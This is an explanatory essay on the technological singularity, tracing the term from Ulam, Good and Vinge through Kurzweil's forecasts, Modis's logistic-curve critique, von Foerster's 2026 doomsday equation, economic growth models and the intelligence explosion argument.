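# The technological singularity: origins, competing meanings, and its use for both superintelligence and life extension

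## Where the word comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by technology. In the most common usage, the break comes when machines become more intelligent than people and begin to design better machines than people could. Writers disagree about whether, when and how fast this could happen, and about what the word means. Some mean only that technology advances faster and faster, while others mean growth that becomes infinite on a definite date, or a future that nobody alive today can foresee.

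Writers on ageing have also used "singularity" for the point at which medicine adds to people's remaining life expectancy faster than the passing years reduce it. Someone who lived to see that point might still die in an accident, but need not die of old age. This event has no necessary connection with machines overtaking people. A superhuman machine might do nothing for human lifespans, and medicine might defeat ageing without one. The same word covers both events partly because of what it meant before anyone applied it to history.

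### The two literal senses

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The usual example is 1/x, which has no value at x = 0 because division by zero has no answer. As x shrinks towards zero, 1/x grows without limit, reaching 10 at x = 0.1 and a million at x = 0.000001. If x is the time left before some date T, the formula becomes 1/(T − t), where t is the present time. This quantity grows without limit as the date approaches and has no value on the date itself. A quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every year, also becomes enormous, but it has a finite value on every date. The two kinds of growth are easy to confuse. *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, a blog essay that otherwise explains the metaphor well, describes 1/x as rising "exponentially" towards infinity.

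The other literal sense comes from physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a spacetime singularity is a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure, and physicists often picture it as an edge where spacetime ends. The most widely accepted criterion is a path that stops short, so that a particle or observer following it would "run out of world" after a finite time. A black hole, a region from which nothing escapes, not even light, typically has a singularity at its centre. The region's boundary, the event horizon, keeps any signal from inside from reaching an observer outside, whereas general relativity makes no predictions at the singularity itself. The physicist Stephen Hawking, in a passage quoted on the Long Now Foundation's website, wrote that the laws of science and our "ability to predict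 the future" would fail at the singularity.

Writers on technology took the idea of runaway growth from the mathematical sense of the word, and the idea of an unforeseeable future from its use for black holes. These features don't always occur together, since a quantity can grow to infinity on a predictable date, and a future can be impossible to foresee even if nothing in it grows especially fast. Neither the mathematical nor the physical sense involves intelligence or medicine, which helps explain how people could apply the word to such different events.

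Many physicists take a singularity in general relativity as a sign that the theory no longer describes the world correctly at that point. When a curve of human progress reaches infinity, it is similarly reasonable to suspect that the equation is wrong.

### Butler, Ulam and von Neumann

The idea that machines might succeed people is older than the word. In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler, who later wrote the satirical novel *Erewhon*, signed it "Cellarius". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, and contrasted their rapid development with the slow progress of animals and plants. He suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things.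 He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that people would one day be to machines what the horse and the dog are to people, and would probably be better off for it. He then called for the destruction of every machine, in a tone that is hard to take entirely seriously.

In his letter, Butler describes machines succeeding humans, but not runaway self-improvement. The change takes "the course of ages", and people make all the improvements. He noticed that machinery already helped to make machinery, but thought machines that could reproduce without human help were very remote.

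The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early electronic computers. He died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote an account of his life for the American Mathematical Society. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) describes one conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that this "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue", but he did not return to the subject.

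This one sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. Ulam did not date the conversation or say which of them brought up the word. He put von Neumann's remark about the future of science in quotation marks in the previous sentence, but used none here. Ulam's first draft, which he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, contains the same sentence word for word (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word of the article.

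"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, and both men would have known it. The function 1/x has a milder kind of singularity at zero, called a pole, where it goes to infinity. Near an essential singularity, a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, and comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Read technically, Ulam's phrase suggests behaviour with no pattern more than a curve shooting upwards. He may not have meant anything so exact, since "essential" is also an ordinary word. But he probably intended the mathematical image, because on the next page he described von Neumann's way of forecasting events as "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation is a method of extending a function beyond its original region, and it cannot reach a singularity.

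The sentence is about technology in general and its effect on how people live, and does not mention machine intelligence. Ulam discussed von Neumann's work on computers and automata elsewhere in the article, but did not connect it with the singularity. The most common error of attribution is to credit von Neumann with having foreseen the singularity in its AI sense, as later writers often do. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did most to popularize the term, quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but added that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress" and not of the creation of superhuman intellect.

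### Good's machine and Vinge's word

The argument that most people now associate with the singularity appeared in print seven years after the obituary, in Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British statistician, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, though he did not call it a singularity. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

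Good started from an existing estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He valued the machine at perhaps a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but admitted that he was unsure whether the figure should be positive or negative. He saw a good chance that the human race would survive indefinitely as a species, which does not imply longer individual lives, but also a possibility that it would become redundant.

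An entry on History of Information, a website about the history of technology, is titled *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. That credit is fair if "the concept" means an intelligence explosion, but misleading if it means all the ideas that now go by the name. Even the intelligence explosion has a forerunner in fiction, John Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution", which the philosopher David Chalmers points to in *The Singularity* (2010).

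Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, linked the word to superhuman intelligence. By his own account, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry comes from his short column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. He wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then have reached "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

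Vinge took the comparison from physics because nobody can see into a black hole. His image combines two things: the horizon, which hides the inside of the black hole, and the singularity at its centre, where the theory fails. He was partly describing a problem for his fellow science-fiction writers, who he thought could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. In his view, anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

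Later writers often overlook the column. Sandberg's survey of the word's many meanings, *Models of a Singularity* (2011), states that Vinge's 1993 essay coined the term. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* mentions the column but dates it January 1993, ten years too late. Vinge's own list of his non-fiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, confirms that the column came first. Beside the 1983 piece he wrote "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

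The meaning began to shift during the lost decade. In a 1989 *Analog* story, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a character explains Singularity as Vinge's name for a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. The explanation does not mention superhuman minds. Only six years after the column, a writer had attached Vinge's name to an idea much closer to what Ulam described.

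### The 1993 paper

Vinge set out the idea at length at VISION-21, a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. A NASA research centre co-sponsored the meeting, and the paper appeared in its proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). People often call it Vinge's NASA paper for that reason, though the forecast was Vinge's and not the agency's. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge listed four ways in which it might come about:

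1. Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. The interfaces between computers and people become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The number of routes made Vinge more confident that one of them would succeed. Only the first is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. He called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because people already embody solutions to the hardest problems.

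Vinge's fourth route, through biology, meant making people more intelligent. Extending their lives, however dramatically, would not have qualified, since for him superhuman intelligence was "the essence of the Singularity". Without it he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". His paper mentions very long life only as something that might follow if everything went well. The biological route also had a model in fiction, Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, which Vinge cited. As the SF Encyclopedia notes, biological technology rather than computing sets off the book's very rapid change from human to posthuman life.

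Vinge based his dates on progress in computer hardware, which the first three routes largely depend on but the fourth does not. "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030," he wrote. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "thirty years from now" has no fixed deadline.

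Vinge reported some evidence that fits the window. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw processing power of the brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed. If so, the hardware of 1992 might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude short, and Vinge conceded that the Singularity might never come. Hardware performance would instead begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work.

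As of December 2026, Vinge's thirty years have passed and his window has four years left. Among the other forecasts that Chalmers collected, Good's date of 2000 has passed, and so has 2021, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 1996 and later gave up. Chalmers was more cautious, writing in 2010 that he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades. Vinge's forecast is hard to judge despite its precise dates, because computers now outperform leading specialists at some kinds of intellectual work and fall short of competent staff at others. Whether the forecast has come true depends on how much a mind must be able to do to count as superhuman.

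### Superintelligence, AGI and takeoff

Superintelligence here means a mind, usually a machine, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, and neither does a machine that is only slightly better than the best people at everything. Chalmers requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is similar but stricter, since the machine must surpass people in all intellectual activities.

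A mind might surpass human intelligence in speed or in quality. In the magazine version of his paper, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge called a mind that only thinks much faster than a person "weakly" superhuman, and kept "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in kind. He asked whether a thousand years of thought by a dog's mind running at very high speed would add up to any human insight. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak form, but that thinking about the strong form was a better way to predict what would follow.

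Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. A system far better than any human at mathematics is still not AGI if it cannot handle the ordinary variety of tasks that people do. Chalmers uses a different threshold, a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared across very different systems. He grants that someone might deny this and adopts it as a simplification. Defining AGI by the work it can do avoids part of this difficulty, but people must still judge how much of the range is enough, so they can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

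Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Estimates of its length differ widely. Vinge wrote of a change "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Chalmers allowed decades for each step beyond human level, which he considered conservative, and noted that some people would say days. Sandberg separates takeoff's speed from its extent. It might happen on the timescale of computation, hardware development, human life or history, and it might be local, with one system or a small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing together.

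## Accelerating change and growth that reaches infinity

Good and Vinge argued from what a superhuman machine could do. Other writers have measured computing power, population or economic output over a long period and extended the trend. This work has produced two different ideas. Accelerating change is the claim that technology advances faster and faster along a smooth curve that can be extrapolated. A finite-time singularity is growth so fast that the equation describing it reaches infinity at a definite date.

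Exponential growth accelerates but never reaches infinity in finite time. People often overlook this and treat a finite-time singularity as a more dramatic name for accelerating change. For example, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter critical of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, explains the word "singularity" by a mathematical function that has "shot off toward infinity", then equates this function with Kurzweil's exponential trend in technological progress.

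### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil, an American known for machines that read text and recognize speech, gave accelerating change its most influential form. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution, because each stage of both processes supplies the means of building the next. Better computers help engineers design better computers, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the rate of exponential growth. Kurzweil called the combined result "double" exponential growth.

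He accepted that the growth from any single method eventually ends, but argued that engineers then move to a new method and growth continues. He expected Moore's law, the trend of shrinking transistors on chips, to end by 2019. His main evidence was a chart of how much computing speed $1,000 bought, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology on the chart, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. The doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966, and to one year by 2001.

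Kurzweil generalized from computing to technology as a whole. He thought that the overall rate of progress was doubling about every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. Doubling every ten years would by itself give a little under 15,000 years' worth. The rest presumably comes from his further assumption that the doubling speeds up. The weak point is the ten-year doubling time. Nobody has a unit for progress in general, so his figure depends on judgements about which changes in history were major and how far apart they came.

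In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil restated the law more narrowly, as the claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. By his figures, a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, when *The Singularity Is Near* came out. That growth is slower than the 2001 essay implied. It amounts to between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or one about every sixteen months, a rate Kurzweil also gives elsewhere in the book. Doubling every year would have produced a factor of about 260,000, and the essay expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. Kurzweil describes the book's new chart, which covers 1939 to 2023, as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. The two charts use slightly different measures, but the later one supports ordinary exponential growth and offers little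 support for double exponential growth.

### What is supposed to happen in 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expects a computer to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He first gave that date in 1999, and he told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that his forecast for 2029 also covered AGI. He expects people to connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He forecasts that this will have multiplied human intelligence many millions of times by 2045, and he calls that event the Singularity. He expects people to merge with the machines, whereas Good expected machines to far surpass human intelligence.

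Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too radical for present minds to grasp. He conceded in 2001 that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and later wrote that rates of change will not become infinite.

The forecast for 2029 looks more plausible than it once did. Kurzweil notes that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was between the 2040s and the 2050s while he was drafting the 2024 book, but had moved to 2029 by May 2022 and was later as early as 2026. The forecast can also be checked, because Kurzweil agreed on detailed rules for the test in a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

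The date of 2045 is much harder to check. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how the 2005 book arrived at it:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10^26 computations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 computations per second, and the world will spend about $10^12 a year on computing.
3. One year's new hardware will therefore supply 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 computations per second, as much as all human brains.
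4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 computations per second, so a year's new hardware will supply a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil placed the Singularity at the fourth step because he thought the third did not expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, found it unclear why machines equal to all of humanity would not already transform society. It suggested the factor of a billion might make sense as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should have happened.

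The date depends heavily on the choice of threshold. A billion-fold increase takes thirty doublings, which would have to come roughly every five months to fit between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. At the doubling time of sixteen months that Kurzweil reported in 2024, they would take forty years and end in the early 2070s. A million-fold threshold would bring the date forward by ten doublings, or about thirteen years. The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil agreed that software was "even more critical" and expected it to come from an exponentially growing understanding of the brain, but AI Impacts points out that he never measured that growth against the growth in hardware.

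An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so no point on it is special. If a quantity doubles every year, its graph for the next ten years is the graph of the last ten with every value multiplied by 1,024, and relabelling the vertical axis makes the two identical. People usually see a "knee" where the graph seems to turn upwards, but Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the knee moves when the vertical scale changes and disappears on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil's statement that the world entered "the sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s therefore cannot be a fact about the curve. Computing may still have become powerful enough by then to affect most people's lives, but showing that requires evidence from outside the graph.

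### Selected milestones and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, has argued with Kurzweil for more than twenty years. Modis collected turning points in the history of the universe, life and humanity from various sources. He assumed that the more a turning point added to the world's complexity, the sooner the next one followed. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reports that the best fit Modis found was a logistic curve, which rises, slows and levels off, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same points and concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade. Modis's later paper, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), fits both types of curve to 27 milestones, and its logistic curve had reached 50.1 per cent of its ceiling in 1990.

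Any such list is subject to selection bias because, as Sandberg observes, we have more information about recent times, and recent events may seem more dramatic. The milestones on a list therefore tend to cluster near the present, and measuring acceleration by the shrinking gaps between them will show acceleration even if there was none. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen separate lists of key events, which showed much the same pattern. Modis answered that the lists were not independent. Even independent lists would have this bias, since their compilers would all have been looking back from about the same date.

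Forecasts are a better test because nobody can choose future milestones in advance. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis looked back after twenty years and reported that the exponential trend had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none appeared. The logistic curve predicted the next one around 2033, and Modis suggested that it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. This is evidence against Kurzweil, but it isn't decisive, because Modis also decided what counted as a milestone. Someone else might count the smartphone, which spread from 2007, or the large language models that Kurzweil cites as evidence of acceleration, which arrived about a decade before 2033.

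Modis's other objection is more general. He holds that natural growth is never exponential for long, because its speed depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room remains. The resulting S-curve has the formula

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint, α the steepness and e the base of natural logarithms. Far below the ceiling, this is almost exactly an exponential curve. Modis calculates that the two differ by 15 per cent once growth has reached about 13 per cent of the ceiling. By then the difference is obvious, and about a sevenfold increase remains. At 1 per cent of the ceiling they differ by only about 1 per cent, which is less than the error in most historical data. Someone who observes only the early part of a trend has no way of telling where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

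Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarizes his argument that each technology builds on the last, in "a cascade of S-curves" that adds up to continuous exponential growth. According to Modis, Kurzweil also concedes that the overall trend must eventually level off, but expects this only after the Singularity. Modis answers that the small S-curves in a cascade fit inside a larger one, which also levels off.

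Modis is right that the growth must end somewhere, but his estimates of where have been poor. He examined American oil production, transistors per chip and world population, and concluded that a trend that has begun to affect society seriously has at most about a fourteenfold increase left. The 2005 book had described Moore's law as approaching its knee, yet the computing power that a dollar buys then grew by Kurzweil's factor of 11,200. That is a broader measure than transistors per chip, which helps Kurzweil, because he argued that progress would continue by other means. In 2005 Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population, but smartphones and social media now connect most of the world's people.

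Modis did better on the economy as a whole, where a logistic curve fitted real US output about three times as well as an exponential one, by a standard statistical measure of error. Rapid progress in computing need not produce equally rapid growth in everything else.

### The equation that reaches infinity

The historian Henry Adams extrapolated a date for runaway progress long before anyone had a computer to measure. Fisher and Severini describe how he began in 1904 with the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and extended his "Law of Acceleration" to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Exponential growth cannot do this. The simplest kind of growth that can has the equation

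dN/dt = kN^(1+e)

where N is the size of the growing quantity, t is time, k is a positive constant and e (here an ordinary number, not the base of logarithms) measures the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate, kN^e. If e is zero, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If e is positive, the rate rises as N grows, so a population twice as large grows more than twice as much in a year.

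To solve the equation, collect the terms in N on one side:

N^−(1+e) dN = k dt

Integrating from a starting size N₀ at time zero gives

N₀^−e − N^−e = ekt

and therefore

N(t) = N₀ / (1 − ekN₀^e t)^(1/e)

The denominator shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at

t* = 1 / (ekN₀^e)

N is infinite at that moment. Since kN₀^e is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1 divided by the product of e and the current growth rate. A quantity that grows by 3 per cent a year reaches infinity in 33 years if e is 1, in 333 years if e is 0.1, and in more than 3,000 years if e is 0.01. Any positive feedback of this form produces a mathematical singularity, but if the feedback is weak, the singularity is too far off for its date to be useful.

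Growth can reach infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes equally long. When e is 1, the next doubling takes half of the time left, the one after it a quarter, and so on, so infinitely many doublings happen before t*.

Kurzweil's double exponential falls just short of reaching infinity in finite time. In the model that Sandberg describes, knowledge grows in proportion to existing knowledge multiplied by computing resources, which grow exponentially and independently of knowledge. Sandberg could not see why they should be independent, given that better knowledge makes the economy richer. Any feedback from knowledge to resources would give the model a finite-time singularity. A small change in the growth rate is enough to make the difference. If knowledge X grows at the rate X(1 + log X), it follows a double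 exponential and stays finite, but if the logarithm is squared, X reaches infinity on a definite date.

In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify theoretically why growth would be proportional to knowledge raised to a power greater than one. He also thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out growth faster than a double exponential. Some economists have rejected equations that reach infinity for the same reason. Sandberg replies that an equation can describe growth accurately for a long time and fail only near the singularity, just as general relativity works well outside the centre of a black hole. Growth must change before t* because it cannot reach infinity, but this is no reason to expect the change to come early.

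### Doomsday: 13 November 2026

The best-known use of the equation was to model human population growth. On 4 November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that a larger human population might instead grow faster, because people can communicate and cooperate, which would make a larger population better at overcoming its environment.

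They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that this formula fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7 per cent. In the general equation, e is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The formula implies a growth rate of 1.48 per cent in 1960, and 1 divided by (1.01 × 0.0148) gives the 67 years that remained until it reached infinity. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. Under the formula, it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

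The choice of 13 November as the exact day was a joke. The fraction 0.87 corresponds to mid-November, and *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. The calculated date had a margin of five and a half years either way, so the passing of 13 November 2026 did not by itself refute the formula, but the number of people alive did. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

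| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Even with doomsday moved to 2032, the latest year within its margin of error, and the other constants unchanged, the formula would give about 25 billion people for 2025, three times the real number.

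For three decades the formula underestimated world population. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby titled a contribution to *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993, whereas Sandberg writes that population has not fitted the curve since 1970. Both can be right, because the growth rate fell below the formula's rate long before the total population fell below the formula's total. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula's rate kept rising, to 2.7 per cent by 1990. Since the real population had started above the curve, the curve did not overtake it until the 1990s.

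The ecologist Corey Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) date the break even earlier. They found that for at least several centuries, larger populations had grown faster, much as von Foerster supposed. This relationship broke down during the 1950s, and by 1962 the world had entered a new phase. The cause was falling fertility, not famine or lack of space. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and now have a little over two. As Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

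That criticism is fair to the equation but less fair to the paper, which ended by discussing birth control. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by cutting the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had meant it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a fixed model cannot predict a system that adapts. Von Foerster had also wanted people to limit population growth before finite resources limited it. World fertility has since fallen to roughly the level the paper recommended.

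The episode is the clearest real test of a finite-time singularity. The formula matched estimates for nearly two thousand years before publication and three decades after it, yet its prediction was wrong by a factor of more than ten. The good fit to past data showed that the feedback had existed, but not that it would continue.

### From population to the economy

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, explains in detail why larger populations should grow faster, which von Foerster had not done. Kremer assumed that income per person stays at subsistence level, so any extra output supports more people instead of making people richer. He also assumed that technology advances in proportion both to its existing level and to the number of people, since more people have more ideas and anyone can use an idea once it exists. These assumptions make the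 population's growth rate proportional to its size. This is the general equation with e equal to 1, almost exactly the value von Foerster had found in the data.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years and found that, over most of history, the population's growth rate was proportional to its size, as the model predicts. As a separate test, he compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500 the largest, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. This is good evidence for the link from people to ideas, although it rests on very few regions. The link from ideas back to people has since broken, as fertility fell while incomes rose.

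That break does not rule out an economic singularity. Output could keep accelerating after population has stopped doing so if people spend new wealth on machines, research or better education for fewer children. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette looked for signs of a singularity in world population, economic output and financial indices. They found that the growth rates of both population and the economy were consistent with a singularity at the same time, 2052 plus or minus ten years. They argued that population, capital, research and technology drive one another, so the combined system can reach a singularity even when no part would do so alone. They expected a transition to "a qualitatively new behaviour" instead of infinite growth, and thought that the transition might already have begun.

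The agreement between the two dates is less impressive than it looks, because Johansen and Sornette added oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches, and the extra adjustable quantities make a good fit easier to obtain. The population half of the result also matches recent growth poorly. If population followed a simple hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2052, it would now be growing by nearly 4 per cent a year, but the actual rate is below 1 per cent.

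David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) is a more careful attempt. Roodman used estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He included random shocks in the model, so it gives a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. In the median case, output reached infinity in 2047. Roodman did not believe this could happen, but he took it as a sign that the economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He also noted that a version of the model with exhaustible natural resources could collapse instead of exploding.

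The general equation gives a rough check on such dates. For output to reach infinity in 2047 with e no greater than 1, the growth rate in 2025 would have to be at least 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. World output grew by roughly 3 per cent that year. The random shocks in Roodman's model could produce such a shortfall, but growth has not accelerated as his central path requires.

According to Sandberg, Robin Hanson, another economist, found that world output over two million years follows a sequence of exponential modes rather than accelerating smoothly. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. The growth rate was roughly constant within each mode, and the change to the next was abrupt. This description fitted the data better than a hyperbola did. Another jump of similar size would make the economy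 double in about two weeks or less, and Hanson thought one might come during the twenty-first century. That forecast extrapolates from only two earlier jumps. But if Hanson's account is correct, steady growth today is weak evidence about whether a jump is near.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus asked what economic statistics should show if computing were about to cause explosive growth. The crucial condition is that information technology can easily replace other inputs, so that the fast-improving part of the economy takes over a growing share of the whole and raises overall growth. Otherwise, the slow-improving parts hold growth back. If explosive growth were approaching, productivity growth should be accelerating, and capital, which includes computers and software, should be taking a rising share of income.

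Nordhaus found that most of these signs were absent. Capital's share had risen, but so slowly that it would take roughly a century to reach the necessary level. The study is useful because anyone can repeat its tests as new figures arrive. However, its data end before the spread of large language models, so it is no longer strong evidence about the present.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation would produce a true singularity. They distinguished growth that speeds up without limit while output stays finite on every date from growth that makes output infinite in finite time. In one of their simplest cases, machines do all the research and the stock of machines grows in step with knowledge. Knowledge then grows according to the general equation, with e measuring how far past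 discoveries help or hinder new ones. If they help, knowledge reaches infinity on a definite date, but if each discovery makes the next one harder to find, e is negative in this case and growth slows.

They also showed that partial automation can be enough if the feedback is strong, but that even almost complete automation can fall short when every task is essential and none can easily replace another. Output then depends on the tasks that improve most slowly, so an economy that has automated 99 per cent of its work might grow only as fast as the last 1 per cent allows.

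## The intelligence explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones treated research in general as work that machines might take over. Good's 1965 argument concerns one kind of research, the design of better machines. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the work that produces better AI, which then does that work better still. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in machine ability that would follow if this process were strong enough. This is a narrower idea than a general economic speed-up, which people also call a singularity (Yudkowsky, 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*).

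### Good's argument in steps

Good made his case in a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would therefore be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

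The third step follows from the definitions, but the fourth does not, although Good thought the conclusion followed "unquestionably". A machine might be better at design than any engineer alive and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Even if it could, each improvement might be smaller than the last, or take longer to find.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Later writers often end the quotation there. Yudkowsky does, and so does *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). In the rest of the sentence, Good set the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

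### Chalmers's version

In a 2010 paper, Chalmers splits Good's leap into smaller steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. AI++ will therefore exist one day.

In each premise, Chalmers assumed that no disaster, lack of interest, deliberate decision to stop or other obstacle would prevent the development. He supported the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. He also thought that a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a brain would be intelligent.

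The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot improve the method to produce much greater intelligence. Chalmers expected AI to come from an "extendible" method, one that developers can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Current methods have been extendible so far, since developers have repeatedly built better models by using more computing power and better algorithms. This does not mean that the same methods will produce machines better than the best humans at everything.

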